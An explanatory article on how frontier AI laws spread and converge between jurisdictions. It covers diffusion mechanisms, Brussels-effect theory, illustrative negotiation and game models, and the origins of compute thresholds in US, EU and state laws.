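# How AI rules spread between jurisdictions and what their convergence does to frontier AI development

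## What does it mean for AI rules to spread and converge?

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, codes and voluntary commitments that apply to the most capable AI models at a given time. Most of it dates from 2023 or later, and much of it is similar across jurisdictions. The European Union, South Korea and three American states have passed binding laws. The G7 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, have issued non-binding principles and codes. Lawmakers read one another's texts and copy them in places. How much they copy is a separate question from whether the copying makes anyone safer, and distinguishing the two requires some defined terms.

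### Why a rule made in one place matters elsewhere

The EU AI Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are examples. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains such models. Lawmakers need a threshold that companies can check for themselves, so several laws use *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, considers training compute a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more compute tend to do better on benchmarks. The EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP. California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, at 10²⁶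 FLOP.

Few companies work at that scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which 50 had authors at American institutions, 30 at Chinese ones and 5 at South Korean ones. OpenAI alone accounted for 19, Google for 12 and Alibaba for 11. "Notable" is a looser class than "frontier", since the people who curate the list also admit models for their historical interest or their citations. At the frontier proper the circle is smaller. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for developers that had crossed California's line by July 2026 and had their headquarters outside the United States and China. In their twenty jurisdictions they found none. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada came closest, on outside estimates of their compute. (Britain is in the sample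 too, so Schwab and colleagues evidently count Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London, as American.)

OpenAI serves around one billion users worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Companies that sell AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, overwhelmingly do business in more than one jurisdiction, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). In most countries, the government therefore faces a product made "by companies it cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it. They give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on training data and safety tuning, which the developer settles before release, but the images can turn up in any country where people use the model. A rule that reaches the developer can change what a billion people use, while a rule that reaches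 only local sellers and users may leave the model unchanged.

### Spreading and growing alike

*Diffusion* is the process by which one jurisdiction's choice of rule changes the chance that another adopts it. The standard definition comes from Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in their *Introduction* to a set of studies on the spread of free markets and democracy. They write that diffusion occurs when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". *Transnational diffusion*, a review of this research, also applies the idea to units other than national governments, so an American state can be the source of a rule or its adopter. For example, Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Illinois modeled its bill on similar ones in California and New York, as part of a push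 for states to build a national framework in place of federal rules.

*Convergence* is an outcome in which the rules of several jurisdictions grow more similar over time, whatever the cause. Knill (2005), in his *Introduction* to a collection of articles on the subject, distinguishes convergence from spread because either can happen without the other. A government may borrow a foreign idea and rework it until little of the original remains, or study a foreign law and decide to do something else. In both cases the foreign rule has influenced the government, but the two sets of rules may be no more similar than before.

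Convergence without diffusion is easier to miss. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, compare it to people who all put up umbrellas when it starts to rain, each responding to the weather rather than copying the others. AI often presents governments with the same problem at the same time. A new model reaches dozens of countries in the same week and its failures make the news in all of them, so two parliaments could each decide to require incident reports without knowing of the other's plans. Simmons and colleagues therefore treat independent decision as the null hypothesis. To establish diffusion, a researcher must show that domestic conditions alone cannot explain when each government acted.

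A shared source can create the same appearance. If two countries each take their definition of an AI system from the OECD, their definitions will match even if neither country has looked at the other's law. This may still count as diffusion on the definition above, which allows for international organisations as go-betweens, but it doesn't show that one country followed the other. The problem arises in AI policy, since Schwab and colleagues found that almost all of their twenty jurisdictions cover the same topics in similar terms, which they take from a handful of international sources. Dates and unusual details help to sort out such cases. Any government might think of asking for incident reports, but two governments that choose the same unusual number or the same peculiar list of harms have probably drawn on the same text.

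*Harmonisation* is narrower than convergence. Holzinger and Knill use the word only when international or supranational law obliges governments to have similar rules. Total harmonisation fixes one standard for everybody, while minimum harmonisation sets a standard that members may exceed. The EU, whose AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, is the only working example for frontier models. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, but Schwab and colleagues conclude that signing it imposes no duty aimed at general-purpose AI models. Any similarity between, say, Korean and Californian law must therefore have other causes. These could include commercial pressure and imitation, and they do not all push standards in the same direction.

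Two more terms concern strictness. A *safety floor* is the least demanding duty that every relevant frontier developer must meet in practice. A *lowest common denominator* is an agreed rule no stricter than the least willing party would accept. The first term describes what developers face, while the second describes the outcome of a negotiation. Even a weak agreement can be a floor, though a low one, if it covers every relevant developer, whereas a strict agreement is not a floor if it leaves out one major developer.

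### Wording, legal force and conduct

Anyone who claims that AI rules are converging needs to specify what is converging. The wording of the rules can become more similar while their legal force remains very different, and both can match without changing what developers do.

Agreement in wording is the easiest kind to find. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded the goals, approaches and principles in 74 national AI strategies. Of these, 71 supported national research and 68 committed to ethical AI. The strategies continued to differ on human rights goals, public participation in governance and principles such as diversity. Faveri and Bhasin call this pattern, in which governments share high-level language but differ on how to act on it, "divergence within convergence". A strategy is a statement of intent,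 and a promise of ethical AI commits a government to very little, so near-unanimity on that point is weak evidence that the rules themselves are alike.

Jurisdictions can also use the same words to mean different things. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) took official texts from the EU, the United States and China and measured which words appear in the same fifteen-word stretch as "safety" more often than chance would predict. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts and "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, where *anquan* means both safety and security, it was "stability". Guo and Zhang infer that the three powers use the same vocabulary to govern different things. This inference goes further than their data, because the collection mixes statutes with executive orders and strategy papers, and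 different kinds of document would put different words near "safety" even if their drafters meant the same thing. The result still shows that counting shared terms is not a reliable test of convergence.

Jurisdictions can cover the same topics with rules of different legal force, so legal force needs a separate comparison. *Binding law* has legal force, while *soft law* means guidance, codes and pledges without it. Schwab and colleagues compared the rules on general-purpose AI in their twenty jurisdictions provision by provision, under four headings: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions under at least three headings, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of those. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they based their headings partly on the EU AI Act,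 so the EU's strong showing is partly a result of that choice. They also left out the United States and China, where the frontier developers are.

A rule's effect on conduct can be weaker or stronger than its legal force suggests. Laws may go unenforced, and Holzinger and Knill call the adoption of a programme "a poor predictor of its implementation". But weak law can also have strong effects. An expert on Japan, which has no binding law on general-purpose AI, told Schwab and colleagues that companies there treat a ministry's guidance as an instruction to obey. Companies may also act alike without any government telling them to. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a *safety framework*, a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.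 Most risk management of this kind was still voluntary. Similar frameworks show only that companies' written policies have converged. Their conduct would converge if they ran similar tests and held back the models that failed them.

### Measuring convergence

When rules differ by degree, their convergence can be measured. Holzinger and Knill measure the *degree* of convergence by how much the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of jurisdictions from their average, falls between two dates. The *direction* of convergence is whether the average moves towards stricter or laxer rules, and its *scope* is the number of jurisdictions and policies involved. Knill lists further measures, including each jurisdiction's distance from an exemplary model, which can grow even while the jurisdictions draw closer to one another.

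An invented example shows that rules can converge while their average strictness barely changes. Three jurisdictions require developers to report serious incidents, one within 30 days, one within 15 and one within 3. The average deadline is 16 days, and the standard deviation is about 11. The three governments then agree on 15 days for everyone. The standard deviation drops to 0, which is complete convergence. The average only drops to 15, even though the most lenient jurisdiction has halved its deadline and the strictest has made its own five times as long.

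The governments could have struck other bargains:

| Outcome | Deadlines in days | Average | Standard deviation | Average distance from the 3-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any agreement | 30, 15, 3 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| 15 days for all | 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| 15 days at most, shorter allowed | 15, 15, 3 | 11 | 5.7 | 8 |
| The slackest rule for all | 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 0 | 27 |

The standard deviation is zero under both the 15-day and 30-day agreements, even though the 30-day agreement is a pure lowest common denominator. The agreement that leaves the most variation also produces the strictest rules on average. Holzinger and Knill expect this result from minimum harmonisation, because laggards have to tighten their rules while leaders can keep theirs.

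The averages don't show how these changes would affect individual developers. A company that serves all three places must already report within 3 days in the strictest one, so a common 15-day rule would give it more time. A company that serves only the place with the longest deadline would lose half its time. Because there are so few frontier developers, it matters a good deal which kind of company is typical, and averaging the governments' deadlines with equal weight doesn't capture this.

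The arithmetic has limited use. Holzinger and Knill warn that direction makes sense only where people can say which end of the scale is stricter, which is rarely possible when governments have chosen different instruments. Nobody can average an outside audit with a published safety policy, for example. A jurisdiction with no rule also has no value to include, and half of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. Even a deadline is an imperfect measure of strictness, because a report after three days may contain guesses that a report after fifteen would have corrected.

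### The main instruments

Eight texts recur in arguments about convergence in frontier AI law. The EU's duties on general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). California's law took effect five months later. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance rules, describes it as the first American state law specifically on the transparency and risks of frontier models. The American texts are all state laws because Congress has yet to enact a comprehensive framework, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes the three states' shared approach as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires annual independent audits, the feature Edinger (2026)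 emphasizes most in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*.

| Year | Instrument | Force | In brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OECD AI Principles | Soft law | General principles for trustworthy AI, revised in 2024 |
| 2023 | Hiroshima code of conduct | Soft law | G7 code for developers of the most advanced AI systems |
| 2024 | EU AI Act | Binding | Duties on general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2025 |
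| 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary | Developers may sign it to help show compliance with the AI Act |
| 2025 | South Korea's AI Framework Act | Binding | In force since January 2026, with a compute threshold |
| 2025 | California's SB 53 | Binding | Signed 29 September 2025, in force since 1 January 2026 |
| 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Binding | Signed December 2025, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
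| 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Binding | Signed 6 July 2026, with annual independent audits |

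## How do rules spread, and when does that raise standards?

California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws within ten months of one another, and Illinois openly drew on the other two laws. A legislature may borrow a rule because it worked elsewhere, because well-regarded governments have it, because a rival has changed its own rules, or because someone more powerful insists. The motive matters for safety because some motives tend to make rules stricter and others can loosen them.

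Simmons and colleagues sorted such motives into four mechanisms: learning, emulation, competition and coercion. The studies they introduced dealt with investment treaties, tax reform, public-sector cuts and democracy, so we can only infer how each mechanism affects safety rules from how it works. Only competition has a reputation for pushing rules in a fixed direction.

### Four reasons to follow another government

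A government *learns* when experience elsewhere changes its beliefs about what a policy does. Suppose South Korea required incident reports, and developers fixed dangerous faults sooner as a result. A minister in Ottawa who read the figures would have a better reason to propose the same requirement. If governments are learning, policies with good measured results should spread and policies with bad results should stall. Standards can then rise or fall, depending on what governments believe the evidence shows. Simmons and colleagues describe a study by Chang Kil Lee and David Strang of rich countries that cut public-sector jobs in the 1980s and 1990s. It found that governments acted on evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth.

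Frontier AI law offers legislators little experience to learn from yet. New York enacted its law in December 2025, before California's had taken effect, so New York's legislators could not have known how California's rules worked in practice. They could still learn from California's drafting and political fights what kind of law can pass, but not much about whether it would work.

*Emulation* occurs when a government adopts a policy because experts or peers consider it proper for a modern state, even though the government can't tell whether the policy works. The evidence for it is that adoption follows shared language, religion or history, or membership of the same professional networks, after a researcher has accounted for the other mechanisms. Countries may also adopt rules they lack the means to carry out. For example, many governments ratified International Labour Organization treaties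 on welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Emulating a strict model therefore raises standards on paper first, and perhaps never in practice. Emulation would spread deregulation just as readily if deregulation became the mark of a sensible government.

*Competition* begins with rival jurisdictions regulating about equally, so companies gain nothing by choosing between them. Then one government loosens its rules. Other governments have a strong incentive to follow if investment moves there, or if they merely believe it will. The evidence for this mechanism is a pattern of adoption among close economic rivals. Simmons and colleagues criticise studies that only measure how open an economy is to trade, because openness puts no pressure on a government unless its rivals change their rules.

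Competition between governments usually lowers standards, but the direction depends on what the companies or investors they hope to attract want. Developing countries were much more likely to sign bilateral investment treaties, which give foreign investors legal redress, when their main rivals for trade and investment had signed. Those governments competed by taking on obligations to investors. If AI companies or their customers came to value a trusted safety certificate, governments might compete to offer one.

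*Coercion* covers threats, conditions on loans or market access, and softer kinds of pressure. A powerful country can also put pressure on others by adopting a policy that changes their options, as when Mexico liberalised its trade after the United States and Canada formed a free trade area. To show coercion, a researcher must identify the powerful actor, establish that it wanted the policy, and find the channel through which it applied pressure. If coercion is at work, the countries most dependent on that actor should adopt the policy first. Standards rise or fall depending on what the powerful actor prefers. Some apparent coercion is welcome, because some governments accept loans from the International Monetary Fund so that it will impose reforms they already wanted.

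In practice the motives mix. Aydin notes in *Understanding how policymakers respond to problems by learning from abroad* that it is often hard to tell whether policymakers had a foreign model forced on them, imitated it without much thought, or studied it. With investment treaties, for example, competition was the strongest influence on which countries signed, but IMF borrowers also signed more often, which may reflect pressure. Signatures also rose in years when treaties were associated with more foreign investment, which suggests learning. Researchers could weigh these influences because many countries had signed or declined to sign. Only a handful of jurisdictions have frontier AI laws, far too few for the same kind of statistical analysis.

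Research on *policy transfer* is better suited to small numbers of cases. *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh 2000) defines policy transfer as the use of knowledge about policies, institutions and ideas from one political setting, past or present, to develop them in another. A transfer study traces a particular item, such as a clause or an agency's design, from its source to its destination. It can show whether a legislature copied a definition word for word, combined parts of several laws, or took only the general idea. This establishes that borrowing happened, which similar wording alone can't do. It doesn't establish why, since a drafter might copy the same clause for any of the four reasons.

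### Races to the bottom and the California effect

Saikawa, in *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards*, summarises a familiar fear about globalisation: environmental rules are costly, so governments that compete for business should end up with the policies of the most permissive among them. Writers often call this outcome the lowest common denominator, although it would result from competition rather than negotiation.

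The evidence for such races is mixed at best. According to the introduction to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a collection of essays on globalisation and national regulation, virtually all scholars who have examined the claim challenge it. The political scientist David Vogel went further in *Trading Up* (1995), arguing that trade can produce a race to the top, which he called the *California effect*. California has a large market and favours strict environmental rules, so a carmaker that wants to sell there must meet its emission limits. Once the company has redesigned its engines, building all its cars that way may be cheaper.

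Later tests of the idea have had mixed results. In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries that export cars and parts to places with stricter emission standards tend to have stricter standards at home. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) studied pollution control costs in each American state from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California".

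These findings are compatible. California's limits on car emissions apply to cars sold there, wherever they are made. But much pollution control takes place in factories, and those limits don't require a factory in Ohio to pollute less. Whether a rule regulates a product or the way it is made may therefore determine whether competition between jurisdictions raises or lowers standards.

### A game between two governments

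Suppose two governments each choose a strict or lax rule for frontier developers. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a government is better off.

| A government's own choice | Rule binds by place of development, other government strict | Rule binds by place of development, other government lax | Rule binds by place of sale, other government strict | Rule binds by place of sale, other government lax |
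|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Lax | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

The first case is a rule that binds developers where they build their models. If both governments are strict, both keep their developers and have safer models, so each gets 3. If both are lax, they keep their developers but face more danger, so each gets 1. If only one is strict, developers move to the lax one, which gains their investment and gets 4. The strict government gets 0 because it loses the investment and its people use the less safe models anyway.

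Each government now does better with a lax rule whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is strict, and 1 instead of 0 if the other is lax. In game theory terms, a lax rule *dominates* a strict one. Both governments choose it and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had been strict. This prisoner's dilemma is the simplest form of the race to the bottom.

If the rule applies to any model sold in the strict country, wherever it was developed, a developer gains little by moving away, because it must still obey the rule to sell there. The strict government still gets 3 when the other is lax. The lax government gets 2.5, because some of the safer models reach its people, but it can't require them and attracts hardly any investment. Each government now does better by being strict whatever the other does, getting 3 rather than 2.5 if the other is strict and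 3 rather than 1 if the other is lax.

The exact numbers matter less than their order. With 3 for two strict governments and 1 for two lax ones held fixed, the result turns on the two payoffs in the mixed case. Strict dominates whenever the lax government gets less than 3 there and the strict one gets more than 1. If both of those inequalities run the other way, lax dominates. Reversing just one of them gives a different game again, and both possibilities are realistic:

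- Developers might sell the safer model everywhere, while the lax government saves the cost of a regulator. Its payoff could rise to 3.2. Each government would then prefer to be strict if the other is lax, and lax if the other is strict. One regulates and the other rides along for free.
- The strict country might be too small a market for developers to bother with. If they stop selling there, its payoff could fall to 0.5. With the lax government's payoff still at 2.5, each government would want to match the other. Two strict governments would stay strict and two lax ones would stay lax, so the outcome depends on what each expects.

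The game assumes that both governments think strict rules are worthwhile. A government that considers them useless would rank two lax rules above two strict ones, and changing where the rule applies wouldn't change its mind. The game also assumes that the danger comes from products on sale. A rule on sales does nothing about a model that its developer uses only in-house or one that is stolen before release, so the strict government's 3 may be too high for some of the risks that frontier AI laws address.

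Repetition could also sustain strict rules in the place-of-development game. If each government stays strict until the other defects and is lax from then on, a defector gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. Neither government gains by defecting as long as each round counts for at least a third as much as the one before. The threat of retaliation works badly if a developer that has moved its staff and data centres never comes back, because the other government then recovers nothing by retaliating.

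### Bradford's conditions for a Brussels effect

The EU's AI Act is mainly a place-of-sale rule, so developers can't escape it by moving abroad. It applies when they supply the EU market, and even to systems outside the EU whose output people use inside it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, has the best-known theory of how such rules spread. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argued that the EU exports its standards without treaties or other governments' cooperation. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version, set out the conditions under which markets spread standards this way.

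For companies to follow a jurisdiction's rules worldwide, its market must be too valuable to abandon. It also needs *regulatory capacity*, meaning the expertise to write rules and the power to punish or exclude companies that break them. Its lawmakers must want strict rules, since a company that already meets a tougher standard elsewhere can ignore a lenient one. The rules must also govern *inelastic targets*, which can't move away. Consumers in Europe are inelastic because they mostly stay there, but money isn't, because it can leave for another financial centre within hours. These four conditions let a jurisdiction control what foreign companies sell on its territory. The rule becomes global only if the product or conduct is also *non-divisible*, meaning that a company prefers one version for every market to several.

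Bradford's example of a failure is an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. It had little effect on American carmakers, which sold virtually no cars in Europe, but it changed what Korean and Japanese companies made. In terms of the game, the Americans could ignore the strict market at almost no cost. Each frontier developer faces a similar choice about Europe, though with far more customers at stake.

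The theory also allows for a standard tougher than any one government intended. If one jurisdiction has strict testing rules and another has strict audit rules, a company that can't offer a different version of its product in each may have to follow both sets of rules everywhere.

Bradford distinguishes a *de facto* effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments pass similar laws. The first can lead to the second, because exporters that already pay to comply with EU rules have reason to lobby for the same rules to apply to their competitors at home. But she considers the *de jure* effect less common. Companies often follow EU rules abroad while foreign governments keep their own laws, which lets those governments free-ride on EU regulation.

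People now use "Brussels effect" for almost any European influence. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four meanings:

- *Extraterritorial application*: an EU law itself imposes duties on companies abroad for what they do within its reach.
- *Legislative emulation*: another country's parliament copies significant parts of an EU law.
- *De facto corporate adoption*: companies voluntarily extend an EU rule to their operations worldwide. This is Bradford's main meaning.
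- *Adoption in international agreements and standards*: the EU gets its approach into a treaty or technical standard, and other countries then put that into their own law.

Greenleaf points out that the fame of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, owes much to parliaments that copied it, which is a different process from the corporate adoption Bradford described. Siegmann and Anderljung, who studied the Commission's draft of the AI Act in 2022, forecast both corporate and legislative adoption for parts of it. Either one would be weak evidence for the other, because a foreign law modelled on the Act may change nothing at a frontier developer that has no business in that country, and a developer that applies EU rules worldwide could change its models for everybody even if no foreign parliament adopts them.

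### When the great powers disagree

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that a "bargaining core" among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. According to the Carnegie Council's review of the book, he defines great powers by market size, and only the United States and the EU qualified. Together they bought 41 percent of the world's imports. When they agree, they can usually impose their rules on other countries, as they largely did with intellectual property rules that many developing countries disliked. When they disagree, Drezner expects rival standards, as with genetically modified crops, or "sham standards" too vague to enforce.

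According to *How Global Should Government Be?*, a Cato Unbound debate about Drezner's book, he holds that coordination tends to fail when the cost of changing domestic rules is too high for the large economies. He also rejects the idea of a general race to the bottom. A large economy doesn't need to loosen its rules to keep companies that need its customers.

Bradford disagrees with Drezner directly. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she argues that companies' practices can converge while great powers quarrel, because "the more stringent regulator prevails". Washington and Brussels don't have to agree if American companies find it cheaper to obey Brussels everywhere. Drezner's rival standards can therefore last only if companies can serve each power with a different product; otherwise, the stricter rule prevails.

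Neither theory fits frontier AI perfectly. Both measure power mainly by customers, but most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and their home governments can pressure them in ways that foreign governments can't. The American government can also retaliate against EU rules through trade policy, which makes Bradford's quiet, market-driven convergence more difficult. Drezner's group of great powers has also grown. In *Transnational Activists, Democracy Deficits, and the Tragedy of the Institutional Commons* (Cato Unbound, 2007), he acknowledged that the rise of Asia enlarges this group and makes agreement harder.

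### Why unanimity favours the least willing state

A second invented example shows why. Three governments are negotiating how many weeks of outside testing a developer must allow before releasing a frontier model. They want 2, 6 and 9 weeks, and each prefers whichever number is closest to its own. Unless all three agree, there is no rule, which means 0 weeks of required testing.

The government that wants 2 weeks dislikes 4 weeks as much as 0, since each is 2 weeks off. It will accept anything up to 4 and veto anything longer. The other two want at least 6 weeks, but they accept 4 because they prefer it to none. A majority vote would have produced 6, because two governments prefer 6 to any longer period and two prefer it to any shorter one.

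The final rule can be stricter than the least willing government prefers, but that government's tolerance sets the ceiling. A skilful negotiator could push that government from 2 weeks to 4, and the others could raise the ceiling further by paying it or offering a concession on another subject. If a fourth government joins and wants only 1 week, the ceiling drops to 2 weeks, and if it wants no rule at all, it would block any rule.

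The outcome depends as much on the fallback, meaning what happens if the talks fail, as on the veto. Suppose developers already allow 5 weeks of testing everywhere, perhaps because one large market demands it, and would continue to do so without an agreement. The government that wants 2 weeks will then veto anything longer than 5, and the other two will veto anything shorter, so the rule stays at 5. A de facto Brussels effect could therefore raise the standard that governments agree on, even when the least willing one has a veto. It could also keep the rule at 5 weeks after most governments have come to want more.

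The EU avoids the problem for much of its legislation. Bradford traces part of its growing regulatory capacity to the shift from unanimity to qualified majority voting. The AI Act rests on the EU's general power to harmonise the internal market, where no single member has a veto. Members do have a veto over corporate tax. When Bradford wrote, Ireland taxed companies at 12.5 percent and France at 34 percent, and Ireland opposed any step towards harmonisation. International bodies that work by consensus cannot outvote a member, so the ceiling in the example applies fully to them.

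### Learning from one another's experiments

In all these theories, someone sets the rules, whether a large market or a group of great powers. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, proposes an alternative taken from the political theorists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. Under *experimentalist governance*, independent jurisdictions share broad goals but don't know which instruments work. Each tries its own approach, watches the others' results, and copies what seems useful. Rules may converge on methods that have worked, or stay different where circumstances differ. The EU would then import ideas about as often as it exported them.

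Crum gives several reasons to expect this for AI. The harms of AI are more uncertain than those that earlier digital laws addressed, so nobody has a finished model to export. Companies have reasons to resist regulation, but they also need it to make customers trust their products. And he expects the market for AI applications to be fragmented, so that companies can adapt their products to each country.

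Crum finds the same openness in the AI Act. Apart from outright prohibitions and a few transparency duties, it mostly prescribes procedures and leaves detailed standards for later. It also contains two competing strategies. National authorities do most of the supervision of high-risk applications, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. Either could come to dominate, and he doubts that other countries will copy such an unsettled design in full.

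Two of these arguments are weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. A carmaker or a hospital supplier can readily adapt an application to each country, but frontier models come from a few companies and are expensive to train. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) draw the opposite conclusion from Crum's because smaller companies build on a few large models, and separate European versions of those models may be too expensive to maintain. Procedural rules are also sometimes easy to copy. The three American state laws, too, rely heavily on procedure (write a safety framework, publish it, report incidents), and the states had little trouble borrowing that from one another.

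Crum is more persuasive about uncertainty. If nobody knows which tests predict dangerous behaviour, regulators could learn more from five different testing regimes than from a single one. But they would learn more only if developers reported comparable results and somebody compared them. Experimentalism also doesn't guarantee higher standards, because regulators who discover that an expensive duty achieves nothing should drop it.

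### Copying the weaknesses too

Almada and Radu raise the problem that a strict law can still aim at the wrong thing, and governments that copy it may copy the error. A scale from lax to strict does not capture this problem.

Their example is the AI Act's treatment of fundamental rights, which they trace to the limits of the EU's powers. The EU can legislate only on some subjects, and the protection of fundamental rights doesn't by itself give it a basis for a law. It therefore built the Act on its power over the internal market and modelled it on product safety law, which treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. That works for an exploding battery, but less well for a practice that wears away a right over time while doing each person very little harm, or for a right that nobody can express as a software requirement. Private standards bodies also decide much of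 the detail, and their legitimacy to define rights is doubtful.

Almada and Radu argue that if the Act spreads, its gaps will too. Companies may believe that compliance is enough to protect rights and pay less attention to what the standards omit. Governments with few technical experts may defer to the EU's judgment, even though their own constitutions would let them legislate on rights directly. Almada and Radu consider the effect on companies more likely. Exporting rules can also make their flaws harder to correct. Almada and Radu describe how the EU pressed for consistency with its Act during negotiations over the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which could have taken a broader approach to rights.

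The argument depends on the Act spreading, but Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, now expects its influence to be limited. Some countries lack the expertise to apply it, and others resist it. He still sees a danger of "regulatory monocultures", in which many laws rely on the same concepts and so share the same weaknesses. That danger applies to frontier safety as much as to rights. If several laws use training compute to identify dangerous models, and developers find ways to build dangerous models with less of it, all those laws will miss the same models.

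### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these accounts predict that AI laws will become similar, so finding similar laws doesn't show which account is right. The accounts differ on who acts, when and why.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Governments loosen rules soon after a close rival does, and developers move towards laxer places | Strict and lax rules coexist for years and no developer moves |
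| De facto Brussels effect | Developers follow the EU rule where no law requires it | Developers make a separate European version or launch there late |
| Great-power agreement | Effective rules appear after the United States and the EU settle, and rival or empty ones before | Companies worldwide follow one power's rule while the other objects |
| Experimentalist learning | Governments point to results, copy what worked and revise their own rules, the EU included | Governments copy before any results exist and never revise |
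| Emulation | Members of the same networks adopt the rule whatever its results, even if they can't enforce it | Adoption tracks results or commercial rivalry and ignores such ties |
| Brussels side-effect | Copies repeat the original's gaps even where the borrower had the power to fill them | Borrowers notice the gaps and fill them |

Almada notes that Brazil's AI bill took its framework from the AI Act but sought to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights, which suggests that countries that borrow a law don't always copy its gaps. He also cites South Korea's law and Japan's bill, which are sometimes described as influenced by the EU even though both avoid its stricter requirements. That could reflect learning, competition for AI investment or domestic preference, and we can't tell which from the texts alone.

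A change in the source law would show more about how rules spread than its first adoption does. If the EU dropped a testing duty, companies that had run the test worldwide only because of the EU should stop, or at least cut back, outside Europe too, while companies that had their own reasons for running it should continue. Governments in a race to the bottom would loosen their rules quickly, whereas governments learning from the EU's experience would wait to see whether anything went wrong. Researchers would need to know what developers did before and after the change, and developers publish little about that.

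## Where did the main ideas in frontier AI law come from?

It is hard to establish why governments borrow rules, but there is good evidence that they have done so in frontier AI law, because legislators have copied sentences and numbers as well as general ideas. Most of the laws share three ideas: the compute threshold, the safety framework and the duty to report serious incidents. The US federal government was the first to put a compute threshold into an official rule, and AI companies wrote the first safety frameworks. Incident reporting is a much older regulatory tool, which the EU and California adapted to AI in quite different ways.

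### The compute threshold

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits the order with showing that governments could administer such a rule, though nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to mislead. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The idea of a reporting rule based on training compute had already spread by then.

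EU negotiators agreed on their own compute threshold in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden's order. They could have taken the idea from Washington, but the dates alone don't establish that, and the threshold they chose was one-tenth as large. On Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's threshold was about half that, so it covered GPT-4, while the American threshold was nearly five times GPT-4's compute and covered only future models.

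The EU's threshold is also less rigid. A developer may try to rebut the presumption that a model above it carries systemic risk, and the European Commission can classify a smaller model as carrying that risk on other grounds. One of these is whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*).

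California's SB 53 returned to the American threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). Biden's order used the same phrase, whereas the EU counts only floating-point operations, so California probably copied the order's wording. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the order left unclear whether the count included fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. SB 53 closed this gap by explicitly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York then copied California's definition word for word in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form.

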